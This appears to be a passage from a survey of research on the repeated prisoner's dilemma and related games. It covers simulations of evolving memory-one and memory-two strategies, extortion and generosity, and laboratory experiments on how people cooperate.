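Most of the simulations repeat one cycle. Each of N players has a strategy and earns a payoff in repeated games against others. Then one player, or everyone at once, gets a chance to change. With a small probability μ, the mutation rate, the player switches to a random strategy. Otherwise the player picks another member of the population at random and copies that member's strategy with probability

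1/(1 + e^(−β(π′ − π))).

Here π is the player's own payoff, π′ is the other member's payoff, and β is the strength of selection. If the other member earns 0.1 more, the chance of copying is 52% at β = 1, 73% at β = 10 and nearly 100% at β = 100.

Many studies assume that mutations are so rare that each mutant either takes over or dies out before the next one appears. In a population of N players, a mutant that earns the same as everyone else takes over with probability 1/N, so selection favours a mutant whose probability is higher than that.

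Such runs can show which equilibria a population finds and how long it stays near them, which the proofs leave open. But they cover only the settings that someone tried, and the settings matter a great deal. Nowak gives several examples:

- **Allowed strategies.** Nowak's mutants usually have a probability close to 0 or 1 in most positions, because each position gets one of these extremes two thirds of the time. When all values are equally likely instead, populations fail to reach the best payoff in many games.
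- **Errors.** Populations in some games do worse once players err in at least about one move in a hundred.
- **Selection.** In a donation game with a benefit of 1 and a cost of 0.95, there is almost no cooperation at β = 0.1. At β = 10,000, a population of 100 spends at most about 15% of its time cooperating, because players hardly ever copy someone who earns less and so rarely escape from defection by chance.

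### Why extortion fails

Adami and Hintze began with an equalizer, (0.99, 0.97, 0.02, 0.01), which holds every opponent to 2 at the standard payoffs. Each cell gives the payoff of the strategy in the row:

| | against the equalizer | against win-stay lose-shift |
|---|---|---|
| Equalizer | 2 | 2.45 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 2 | 3 |

The equalizer beats win-stay lose-shift in every match, by 2.45 to 2. But both strategies earn the same against an equalizer, and win-stay lose-shift earns more than the equalizer does against a win-stay lose-shift player. Win-stay lose-shift therefore has the higher average in any mixed population. Adami and Hintze simulated 1,024 players, each scored against eight randomly chosen opponents, and averaged 40 runs. The equalizer's share of the population fell whether it started at 40% or 60%.

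The equalizer does beat some strategies, including a lenient cooperator, (0.935, 0.229, 0.266, 0.42), which earns 2.11 against itself while the equalizer earns 2.125 against it. Yet when Adami and Hintze started with only equalizers and let each probability mutate at a rate of 1%, the population evolved towards this cooperator within about 500 generations. An equalizer's probabilities must satisfy exact equations, and a random change to one probability usually violates them.

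Extortioners have a worse problem, since they earn only 1 against each other. Suppose that one mutant joins N − 1 extortioners and earns 1 + g against each of them. Each extortioner earns 1 + χg against the mutant but 1 against all the others, which averages

1 + χg/(N − 1).

The mutant scores higher than the extortioners whenever the population size N is greater than χ + 1. With χ = 3, an unconditional cooperator already does better than the extortioners in a population of five. In a population of 100, the cooperator averages 1.91 and the extortioners about 1.03. Extortion succeeds in very small populations because a player there gains a lot from holding back a single rival.

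### Why generosity does better

Stewart and Plotkin prove that some generous strategies are robust under weak selection, meaning that no mutant has more than the neutral 1/N chance of replacing them. This holds even though a generous player falls short of the mutual-cooperation payoff R by χ times as much as her opponent.

The calculation is short. Suppose a mutant earns R − f against the generous residents, who then earn R − χf against the mutant. At best, mutants earn R against each other. The residents are robust if

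(2N − 1)(R − f) ≤ (N + 1)(R − χf) + (N − 2)R.

The terms in R cancel, and what remains is

χ ≤ (2N − 1)/(N + 1).

The limit is 1.73 for ten players and 1.97 for a hundred, and it approaches 2 as the population grows. A generous player can therefore tolerate losing almost twice as much as a defector, but no more. Longer memory doesn't help the mutant, because no pair of players can average more than R when 2R > T + S.

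For two players the limit is 1, which leaves no room for generosity.

Their simulations use a donation game with a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1. They ran 1,000 populations of 100 players, all starting with extortion, and allowed only zero-determinant strategies. On average, the populations moved from extortion to generosity. Adaptive dynamics predicts the same direction for such strategies, but in these simulations mutants could also change χ, and chance affected the outcome.

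Next they allowed all memory-one strategies and ran the simulations until ten million mutants had taken over. Except in very small populations, the players spent more than 100 times as long near the robust generous strategies as they would have without selection. They spent less time than expected near extortionate strategies. "Near" means within a distance of 0.05, which covers only a tiny part of the space, so populations were not necessarily generous most of the time.

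Stewart and Plotkin also ran contests between generous strategies and well-known ones, in populations of 2 to 1,000. Defectors did best in the smallest populations. In larger ones, win-stay lose-shift and generous strategies did best, and which of them ranked first depended on the population size, the mutation rate and the other strategies in the contest.

### When a smaller choice of strategies wins

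All these players choose from the same set of strategies. In *Direct reciprocity between individuals that use different strategy spaces* (2022), Schmid, Hilbe and colleagues gave different players different sets. Some could use any memory-one strategy, some only reactive strategies, and some only unconditional strategies, which cooperate with a fixed probability.

The simulation follows two players in a donation game with a benefit of 1, rather than the usual population. At each step, one player tries a random strategy from the allowed set and keeps it with a probability that depends on how much it improves their payoff. The payoffs below are averages over a billion steps at β = 100. Each cooperation rate is the payoff of two players of the same kind divided by the payoff for mutual cooperation.

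| Cost | Memory-one player's payoff, then reactive player's | Cooperation: two memory-one players | Two reactive players | Two unconditional players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.377, 0.402 | 60% | 48% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 0.091, 0.142 | 27% | 23% | 2% |
| 0.8 | 0.004, 0.033 | 12% | 8% | 1% |

The reactive player does better than the memory-one player at every value of the cost, although two memory-one players cooperate the most. Schmid and colleagues then used payoffs like these to calculate which kind of player would spread in a large population.

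At a cost of 0.2, memory-one players can spread even though they lose to reactive players. They earn 0.478 against each other, while a reactive player earns 0.402 against them. By these payoffs, they take over once they make up about 6% of the population. At a cost of 0.5, a reactive player earns 0.142 against memory-one players, who earn only 0.135 against each other. Reactive players therefore take over, and everyone ends up earning 0.114. Schmid and colleagues call this a memory dilemma. When selection is weak (β = 10 or below), memory-one players do not take over at any value of the cost.

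Every reactive strategy is also a memory-one strategy, so a memory-one player could use whatever a reactive player uses, but has more trouble finding it. An unconditional player who draws a strategy at random gets a cooperation rate below 10% one time in ten. A random memory-one strategy combines four draws, so it usually cooperates at a moderate rate, which is a disadvantage when the best reply is to defect.

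To test this explanation, Schmid and colleagues gave every player four random numbers. When players with less memory had to average them, the dilemma disappeared and memory-one players won at every cost level. When they could use the most extreme numbers instead, the dilemma returned. So the advantage comes from a quicker search, not from having less information in itself. The dilemma also weakened when players sometimes copied each other, as they do in most population simulations.

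### One round of memory or two

Nowak compares populations in which everyone has the same memory. The simulations cover 289 games, including prisoner's dilemmas, snowdrift games, stag hunts and harmony games (where cooperating is always the better action). Most runs use β = 10 and last a million generations.

With 100 players and a mutation rate of 1 in 10,000, many populations remain stuck at low payoffs. With 1,000 players and a mutation rate of 1 in 100, memory-one populations reach the highest possible average payoff in all prisoner's dilemmas, stag hunts and harmony games, but not in most snowdrift games. Memory-two populations reach it in every game, by cooperating constantly or by taking turns, depending on which gives the higher average payoff.

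In the donation game, efficiency and the cooperation rate are the same number. With a benefit of 1 and a cost of about 0.95, memory-two populations had these cooperation rates:

| Players | Median cooperation rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 54% |
| 1,000 | 97% |
| 10,000 | 99% |

Memory-one populations also reach about 97% cooperation at a cost of 0.95 when selection has the right strength, so population size matters more in this game than a second round of memory. At a cost of 0.99, they need about 2,500 players to cooperate at all, and they reach about 91% cooperation with 100,000 players.

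Cooperation breaks down when players who reciprocate gradually become too lenient and defectors move in. In a large population, frequent mutations slow this drift by keeping a variety of strategies in play. With 1,000 players, periods of cooperation last up to about 50,000 generations, roughly two and a half times as long as when mutations are very rare. With 100 players, more frequent mutations only shorten these periods. At either population size, mutations shorten periods of defection by introducing strategies like tit-for-tat.

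The snowdrift game is where the second round of memory makes a difference. Two memory-one rules give the best average payoff when alternating beats constant cooperation:

| Rule | After CC, CD, DC, DD | What two such players do |
|---|---|---|
| Swap | (1/2, 0, 1, 1/2) | exchange roles every round |
| Hold | (1/2, 1, 0, 1/2) | keep their roles until an error, then draw new ones |

Swap is stable, but populations that start from random strategies tend to reach Hold first. Against random opponents, a Hold player spends 59% of rounds in CD or DC, which are the more profitable outcomes on average, while a Swap player spends only 51% of rounds there.

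Greedier versions of Hold then replace it. If the defector has the better role, a player who never cooperates after CC or DD gets that role more often. Once everyone plays this way, two players spend about half their rounds in mutual defection, waiting for one of them to cooperate by mistake, and Swap can no longer invade. Nowak calls this the Hold-trap. Memory-two players avoid it because they have many stable and efficient versions of both rules.

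The trap appears mainly when S is greater than R, so that a driver who shovels alone is better off than one who shares the work. The snowdrift payoffs used earlier lie outside this range, and one round of memory should be enough there.

### Networks and small groups

In real populations, people mostly deal with the same few others. *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* (Sun, Su and Wang, 2025) places players on a network where they play the donation game with their neighbours and copy them. The simulations have 50 players and very weak selection (β = 0.005).

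Let τ be the benefit-to-cost ratio above which cooperation exceeds 50% when neighbours play only one round. For endless games without errors, the threshold becomes

(Lτ + 1)/(τ + L),

where L depends only on the allowed strategies. It is 5 for deterministic reactive-1 strategies and about 2.2 for deterministic memory-one strategies. On a network with τ = 10, repetition therefore lowers the required ratio from 10 to 3.4 or 1.9 respectively.

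L falls further with two and three rounds of memory, provided that the game is likely to continue, since short games give players few rounds to remember. Errors also reduce the benefit of repetition, and with deterministic reactive-1 strategies, any errors remove it completely. Sun and colleagues conclude that longer memory promotes cooperation, but their thresholds measure how easily cooperation passes 50%, not how high it goes.

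Murase and Baek (2023), in *Grouping promotes both partnership and rivalry with long memory in direct reciprocity*, compare cooperation rates under deterministic memory-one and memory-three strategies in a donation game with a cost of 1 and one error per million moves. When eight players all play each other and the benefit is 6, the cooperation rate is about 100% with memory one and about 80% with memory three. The longer memory allows mutants that exploit win-stay lose-shift and still cooperate with each other. With a benefit of 1.5, cooperation is difficult with either memory length.

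Longer memory helps much more when Murase and Baek divide the population into 1,000 pairs. Players play only with their partner but sometimes copy someone from another pair. A strategy therefore has to avoid falling behind its partner and earn enough for players in other pairs to copy it. Win-stay lose-shift can fall behind its partner, and always-defect earns too little to be copied, so in memory-one populations the two coexist and cooperation stays at an intermediate level.

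Friendly rivals pass both tests. They need at least two rounds of memory. With three rounds available, cooperation comes close to 100% even when the benefit is low. Friendly rivals are the most common type as long as mutations are frequent enough to keep out more lenient cooperators, but they remain rare in the population of eight, where partners or rivals do well enough.

### Why followers stop copying

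LaPorte and colleagues vary the order of moves in a simulated population of 50 players. The players play a donation game with a benefit of 5, a cost of 1 and δ = 0.99. Selection has strength β = 10, and in a tenth of the updates a player tries a new strategy. The population starts close to permanent defection and goes through 100 million updates.

Each player uses a memory-one strategy when moving simultaneously or leading, and a separate rule when following that depends only on the leader's current action. Whether a round has a leader, and which player leads, is random.

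Cooperation is highest when all rounds are simultaneous and falls as leader–follower rounds become more common. When leader–follower rounds are rare, followers usually learn to copy the leader. When these rounds make up most of the game, followers tend to defect whatever the leader does. Leaders then have little reason to cooperate, since they lose 1 and get nothing back in that round.

A likely reason for the change is that followers in this model have no memory. Suppose X leads and cooperates, and Y follows and defects, which raises his payoff by 1. X can punish him in the next round if she leads or moves simultaneously, but not if she follows, because she then ignores the past. If she forgives with probability x, he loses 5(1 − x) on average when she can punish. Ignoring the slight discounting, this deters him in purely simultaneous play if x is at most 0.8. When every round has a leader,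 X can punish only half the time, and the limit drops to 0.6. Forgiveness between 0.6 and 0.8 can therefore sustain cooperation in simultaneous play but encourage defection when every round has a leader.

LaPorte and colleagues show results for only one set of parameters and recommend testing others. Followers who could remember earlier rounds might also behave differently.

### Memory in tournaments

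In a tournament, every strategy plays the others and players do not copy each other's strategies, so a strategy succeeds by scoring well against a fixed and varied field. *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (Glynatsi, Knight and Harper, 2024) reports about 45,600 tournaments at the standard payoffs, with entrants drawn at random from 195 strategies.

Memory was measured as the number of rounds a strategy uses divided by the length of the match. Longer memory correlated with better final rank, with a coefficient of about 0.1 in standard tournaments and 0.08 in tournaments with errors. After accounting for other features, going from no memory to complete memory improved a strategy's rank by about 1% of the field, or two places among 195.

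Despite its short memory, a memory-one strategy tuned by computer search typically finished in the top 5% of standard tournaments, though several strategies with longer memories ranked higher. Zero-determinant strategies generally did poorly. Glynatsi and colleagues suggest that these strategies try to exploit every opponent and, without a longer memory, cannot return to cooperation when they meet a strong one.

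## Laboratory experiments with people

An experiment cannot go on forever, so researchers let chance decide when a repeated game ends. After every round, a computer continues the game with probability δ, which the players know. Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan introduced this method in 1978. According to Ghidoni and Suetens's *Online Appendix to “The Effect of Sequentiality on Cooperation in Repeated Games”*, players in their games with δ = 0.5 saw a virtual coin toss after each round, and the game continued only if it landed heads.

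The computer then pairs everyone with another anonymous partner for a new game with the same payoffs and the same δ. A session can contain dozens of games, and the practice changes how people play. In their survey, Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled 15 papers with 2,415 participants and 157,170 choices, and estimated how often people would cooperate in the first round of Roth and Murnighan's game:

| | δ = 0.105 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.895 |
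|---|---|---|---|
| Roth and Murnighan's participants | 19% | 30% | 36% |
| Estimate, first game | 49% | 55% | 62% |
| Estimate, seventh game | 30% | 49% | 69% |
| Estimate, fifteenth game | 20% | 50% | 81% |

Roth and Murnighan's participants played only one repeated game at each δ, against a program. This probably explains why early researchers thought repetition had little effect.

A higher δ also means more rounds on average, which might itself encourage cooperation. Dal Bó, in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (2005), therefore compared games that ended at random with games of a known length equal to the random games' average. People cooperated more when the end was random, as the theory predicts.

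### What predicts cooperation

In their 2011 experiment, Dal Bó and Fréchette had 266 students in New York play between 23 and 77 repeated prisoner's dilemmas each. T, P and S were always 50, 25 and 12. R was 32, 40 or 48, and δ was 1/2 or 3/4, which gave six treatments. Cooperation was an equilibrium in five of them and also risk dominant in three. The table shows how often people cooperated in the first round of a game:

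| Cooperation is | Games starting in rounds 1–10 of the session | Games starting in rounds 111–120 |
|---|---|---|
| not an equilibrium | 29% | 6% |
| an equilibrium but not risk dominant | 31% | 22% |
| an equilibrium and risk dominant | 47% | 71% |

People learned to defect when cooperation was too risky, even if it was an equilibrium. Risk dominance did not guarantee cooperation either. In three of the nine sessions where cooperation was risk dominant, people cooperated less in the last game than in the first.

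The basin of always-defect gives a finer prediction. It measures how likely a player must think the partner is to cooperate before cooperating earns more than defecting. Dal Bó and Fréchette used it to fit an equation for cooperation in the first round of the last game. If earlier games lasted as long as expected, the equation gives a cooperation rate of 93% for a basin of 0.16, 59% for 0.38 and 15% for 0.72. People cooperated more if earlier games had run longer than expected or if their previous partner had cooperated in the first round, so cooperation rates could diverge between two groups playing the same game.

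The pooled data also support counting both the temptation to exploit (T − R) and the fear of being exploited (P − S), which risk dominance weights equally. By the fifteenth game in the survey, raising the temptation by R − P lowers cooperation by about 16 percentage points, and raising the fear by the same amount lowers it by about 14. The estimates are too imprecise to show that the weights are exactly equal.

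The stakes in New York were small. A point was worth 0.6 cents, so when R = 48, a player who defected on a cooperator earned only 1.2 cents more in that round than by cooperating.

### Letting one player move first

If the sucker's payoff discourages cooperation, players should cooperate more when one of them is protected from it. Ghidoni and Suetens tested this by comparing simultaneous play with games in which one player moves first and the other follows in every round.

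In this model, each player either always defects or cooperates until the other defects. A follower who uses the second strategy never receives the sucker's payoff, and so does not need to trust the leader. The follower does at least as well by cooperating as by defecting whenever δ is at least (T − R)/(T − P), the usual threshold for grim trigger. A leader who knows the follower's payoffs can predict this and will cooperate under the same condition. The model therefore predicts full cooperation whenever cooperation is an equilibrium, and no cooperation otherwise.

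The experiment in Valencia used the same payoffs and values of δ as the one in New York, so the required δ was 0.72, 0.40 or 0.08, depending on R. The 540 participants each played 50 repeated games in one treatment, with 30 people in each simultaneous treatment and 60 in each sequential one. In the sequential treatments, the computer randomly assigned roles before each game, and players kept them throughout the game. Participants earned €22.70 on average, including a fixed fee and their points from one randomly chosen game, worth ten cents per point.

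The table shows first-round cooperation, averaged over the last 20 games. The third column applies the New York equation to each basin.

| R and δ | Basin, simultaneous play | Prediction from New York | Simultaneous players | Leaders | Followers, if the leader cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32, 0.5 | 1 | 6% | 3% | 10% | 44% |
| 40, 0.5 | 0.72 | 15% | 16% | 62% | 73% |
| 48, 0.5 | 0.38 | 59% | 51% | 95% | 93% |
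| 32, 0.75 | 0.81 | 10% | 25% | 70% | 83% |
| 40, 0.75 | 0.27 | 79% | 79% | 89% | 89% |
| 48, 0.75 | 0.16 | 93% | 96% | 95% | 95% |

In the second, third and fourth rows, cooperation was 38 to 41 percentage points higher when players moved in turn than when they moved simultaneously, counting both roles and all choices. Moving in turn made little difference where cooperation was already common or was not an equilibrium. This is strong evidence that the fear of being exploited, and not only the temptation to exploit, keeps people from cooperating.

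However, the all-or-nothing prediction was too extreme. Cooperation in the sequential games still rose with R and δ, and in the first row many followers returned a leader's cooperation although defecting would have earned them more. Leaders in that row had reason to be cautious, because cooperating earned them more than defecting only if at least 48% of followers returned it, and 44% did.

Ghidoni and Suetens attribute these departures to differences between people. In the first row, a few participants accounted for most of the followers' cooperation, and in the most favourable treatments a few accounted for most of the defections. But the same person may not behave the same way in every game. In *The Variability of Conditional Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner’s Dilemmas* (Gächter, Lee and Sefton, 2022), the same people played eight games with different payoffs. Few followers returned cooperation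 in all eight, and most changed their strategy as the payoffs changed.

*A New Approach to the Analysis of Cooperation Under the Shadow of the Future* (Kartal and Müller, 2021) explains the pattern with a model in which players do not know each other's tastes. The model predicts that followers who have seen cooperation will cooperate most, then leaders, then simultaneous players. The first, second and fourth rows show this order clearly. In the other three rows, leaders and followers cooperate about equally often. Kartal and Müller's own experiment used a game in which cooperation was not an equilibrium. Ghidoni and Suetens report that moving in turn raised cooperation in that experiment by about 20 points.

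These results contrast with the simulations of LaPorte and colleagues, in which cooperation declined as leader–follower rounds became more common. But the simulated followers ignored all earlier rounds, and the roles could change from one round to the next. In Valencia, participants could review every earlier action on their screens. The leader also kept the same role and could punish a defection by defecting first in the next round.

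With δ = 0.5, more than half of the Valencia games ended after one round, so the table mainly shows how people played the first round.

### Games other than the prisoner's dilemma

In *Five Indefinitely Repeated Games in the Laboratory*, Engle-Warnick (2007) kept δ at 0.8 and varied the game. Each of the 214 participants played one of the five games 20 times, with a new partner each time. Payoffs were in Canadian cents.

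The game that Engle-Warnick calls hawk-dove is a prisoner's dilemma with T, R, P, S = 180, 90, 60, 0. Cooperation is an equilibrium from δ = 0.75 but is risk dominant only from 0.83, so risk dominance favours defection at δ = 0.8. About half the players defected in the first round of the first game, and defection became more common over the session.

The coordination game resembles the stag hunt. "Low" pays 90 whatever the other player does, while "high" pays 120 if both choose it and 0 otherwise. In a single round, high is worth choosing only if the other player is at least 75% likely to choose it. In the repeated game, a player can try high once and switch to low for good if the other player chose low. At δ = 0.8, this strategy is worth trying if the other player is at least 37.5% likely to use it too. High became more common over the session, although low is risk dominant in a single round.

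In both games, play moved in the direction that risk dominance predicts for the repeated game. This could be a coincidence, since there was only one value of δ and four sessions per game. People also failed to capture most of the gains. In the coordination game they averaged 92 cents per round, only 2 cents more than they could have had for certain.

In chicken, the payoffs were 90 each if both drivers swerved and 30 each if neither did. If only one swerved, that driver earned 60 and the other earned 180. Taking turns would have earned each driver an average of 120. They averaged 83, less than they would have earned by always swerving, and they swerved less often as the session went on. Efficient turn-taking was similarly difficult to reach in the snowdrift simulations with one round of memory.

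The trust game gives the first player a safe payoff of 60 for not trusting the second. If the first player trusts, the second can split the gains at 90 each or take all 180. Players in the first role averaged 60.4 cents, so trusting gained them almost nothing overall, and those in the second averaged 82.5. In the fifth game, a version of matching pennies, people chose each side about half the time, as in equilibrium.

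### How far back people look

Engle-Warnick also measured which earlier events in a game predicted a player's next choice. The partner's last action predicted it in every game except matching pennies, although in the trust game this held only for the first player. In the coordination game, players were also less likely to choose high if their partner had chosen low in any earlier round. First players in the trust game were likewise less likely to trust a partner who had betrayed them in an earlier round. Some people therefore look back further than one round, at least when deciding whether to take a risk on someone.

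Another method is to list possible strategies and find the mix that best explains everyone's choices, allowing for mistakes. For their 2011 experiment, Dal Bó and Fréchette included six strategies, one of which punishes for two rounds. Always-defect and tit-for-tat alone accounted for 80% of the choices in late games. Ghidoni and Suetens also included several memory-two strategies and found that these strategies added little to the explanation.

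The result depends on the list. Backhaus and Breitmoser (2021), in *Inequity Aversion and Limited Foresight in the Repeated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, estimated the five probabilities of a memory-one strategy directly, from 145,000 decisions in 12 experiments. They found three types of player:

| Type | First round | After CC | After CD or DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defectors | defect | defect | defect | defect |
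| Cautious cooperators | sometimes cooperate | nearly always cooperate | randomise | nearly always defect |
| Strong cooperators | usually cooperate | nearly always cooperate | randomise | nearly always defect |

The two cooperative types play the semi-grim strategies that Breitmoser described earlier. Backhaus and Breitmoser report that no mixture of deterministic strategies fits the data as well, even if players can switch strategies between games.

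When δ rises, the share of defectors falls, but the strategies of the two cooperative types hardly change. This is evidence against Breitmoser's earlier theory, in which semi-grim players are indifferent between cooperating and defecting after every outcome, because their probabilities of cooperating would then have to change with δ. Backhaus and Breitmoser now explain the strategies by assuming that players dislike unequal payoffs and look only one round ahead.

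People can also state their strategies themselves. In the experiment described in Dal Bó and Fréchette's *Online Appendix “Strategy Choice in The Infinitely Repeated Prisoners’ Dilemma”*, participants first played normally and then wrote down a plan, which they could revise between games. In the last part, the computer played about 15 games according to each plan, so a careless answer could cost money. In some sessions, participants could choose from a menu that included strategies with longer memory, such as tit-for-two-tats. Fewer than one in ten of the 126 final plans listed from these sessions required memory of more than the last round.

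The stated plans mostly agreed with the strategies that Dal Bó and Fréchette inferred from choices. The one large exception was the game with R = 48 and δ = 3/4, where 36% of participants planned to play tit-for-tat but the inferred share was 13%. The two methods are hard to reconcile in such a game because tit-for-tat and grim trigger produce the same choices as long as both players cooperate. The written plans could not show whether people randomise, because participants had to name a definite action for each situation.

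Short games may also make longer memories harder to detect. A player can use two rounds of memory only from the third round on, which only 25% of games reach at δ = 1/2 and 56% at δ = 3/4.

A longer memory should be more useful when players make mistakes, since a single defection may then be an accident. In a 2012 experiment by Drew Fudenberg, David Rand and Anna Dreber, the computer sometimes carried out the opposite of the action a player had chosen. Where cooperation was an equilibrium, the successful strategies were lenient, meaning they did not retaliate for a first defection. A deterministic strategy needs more than one round of memory to do this, so such errors seem to make people look further back.

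### Facing a fixed strategy

*Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) reports an experiment on how people respond to extortion. Each of 60 biology students played 60 rounds against one of four programs, with the standard payoffs in units of ten euro cents. Two programs were extortionate and two were generous, with χ = 3 for the strong version of each and 1.5 for the mild version. The strong extortioner opened with D and played (9/13, 0, 7/13, 0). The strong generous program opened with C and played (1, 2/11, 1, 4/11).

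The table gives average payoffs per round in cents. The last column gives the person's payoff, calculated by assuming that the program enforced its line exactly. For the two strong programs, these figures agree with the participants' total earnings.

| Program | Program and person, if the person always cooperated | Program, observed | Person, from the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong extortion | 37, 19 | 19.2 | 13 |
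| Mild extortion | 33, 25 | 20.8 | 17 |
| Mild generosity | 30, 30 | 23.5 | 26 |
| Strong generosity | 30, 30 | 23.7 | 28 |

The extortioners earned more than the people they played, as the proofs guarantee, but less than the generous programs. People cooperated in 34% of rounds against extortioners, compared with 68% against generous programs. In the last ten rounds, a third of those facing an extortioner never cooperated, and fewer than 14% always did. Of those facing a generous program, one in 30 never cooperated, and more than 63% always did.

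For every ten percentage points by which a person reduced their cooperation, the strong extortioner lost 2.9 cents per round and the person lost 1.1 cents. Hilbe and colleagues see this refusal to cooperate as a way of punishing unfairness, since the monetary incentives to cooperate were similar in all four treatments. More than half of the participants said afterwards that equality had influenced their decisions.

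However, simple reciprocity could explain much of the difference. Across the experiment, people cooperated 81% of the time after the program had cooperated and 22% of the time after it had defected. Someone who cooperated at these rates against all four programs would cooperate in about 37% of rounds against the extortioners and 63% against the generous programs. That accounts for roughly three quarters of the observed gap without assuming any special reaction to extortion. An extortioner never cooperates after mutual defection, so a reciprocal player easily gets stuck there, while a generous program sometimes cooperates, which gives the player a chance to reciprocate.

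The experiment also only partly tested commitment. The programs could not change their strategies, but the participants did not know this, or even that they were playing against a program. Press and Dyson's gradient climber knows exactly how each small change affects his payoff, whereas the participants had to work out from a random-looking sequence of moves that cooperating would raise their payoffs. Sixty rounds may not have been enough for this. Their cooperation with extortioners rose from 30% in the first ten rounds to 40% in the last ten, but the change was not statistically significant.

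People who try extortion face similar resistance. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, Becks and Milinski (2019) offered some players a €10 bonus for outscoring their partner. Players who behaved like extortioners earned less from the game than generous players in a treatment without a bonus, because their partners often defected in response. Extortion was worthwhile only because of the bonus, and the extortioners did not become more cooperative when their partners resisted.

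Among players who had the power to have a partner replaced, those who extorted earned more than those who did not. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (2016), powerful players who extorted earned 27.1 cents per round and their partners earned 16.1, while powerful players who did not extort earned 22.1, as did their partners. The powerful players chose for themselves whether to extort, so part of the difference may reflect the partners they happened to have.

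D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, come closer to an observable commitment. They used a trust game in which the first player does best by cooperating if the second cooperates more than a quarter of the time. The second player can therefore gain by cooperating only some of the time, if the first can tell how often. Participants met a different partner in every round. In one treatment, the first player saw only the second player's last action. In the other, the first player saw the share of all earlier rounds in which the second player had cooperated.

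None of the 27 second players in the first treatment averaged more than the payoff from mutual cooperation. In the second treatment, 10 of 29 did when they chose round by round, and 17 of 29 did when they had to fix a probability of cooperating in advance. The most common fixed probability was 75%. First players tolerated this much defection when they could see the overall record, but they could not tell from a single past action whether a partner usually cooperated.
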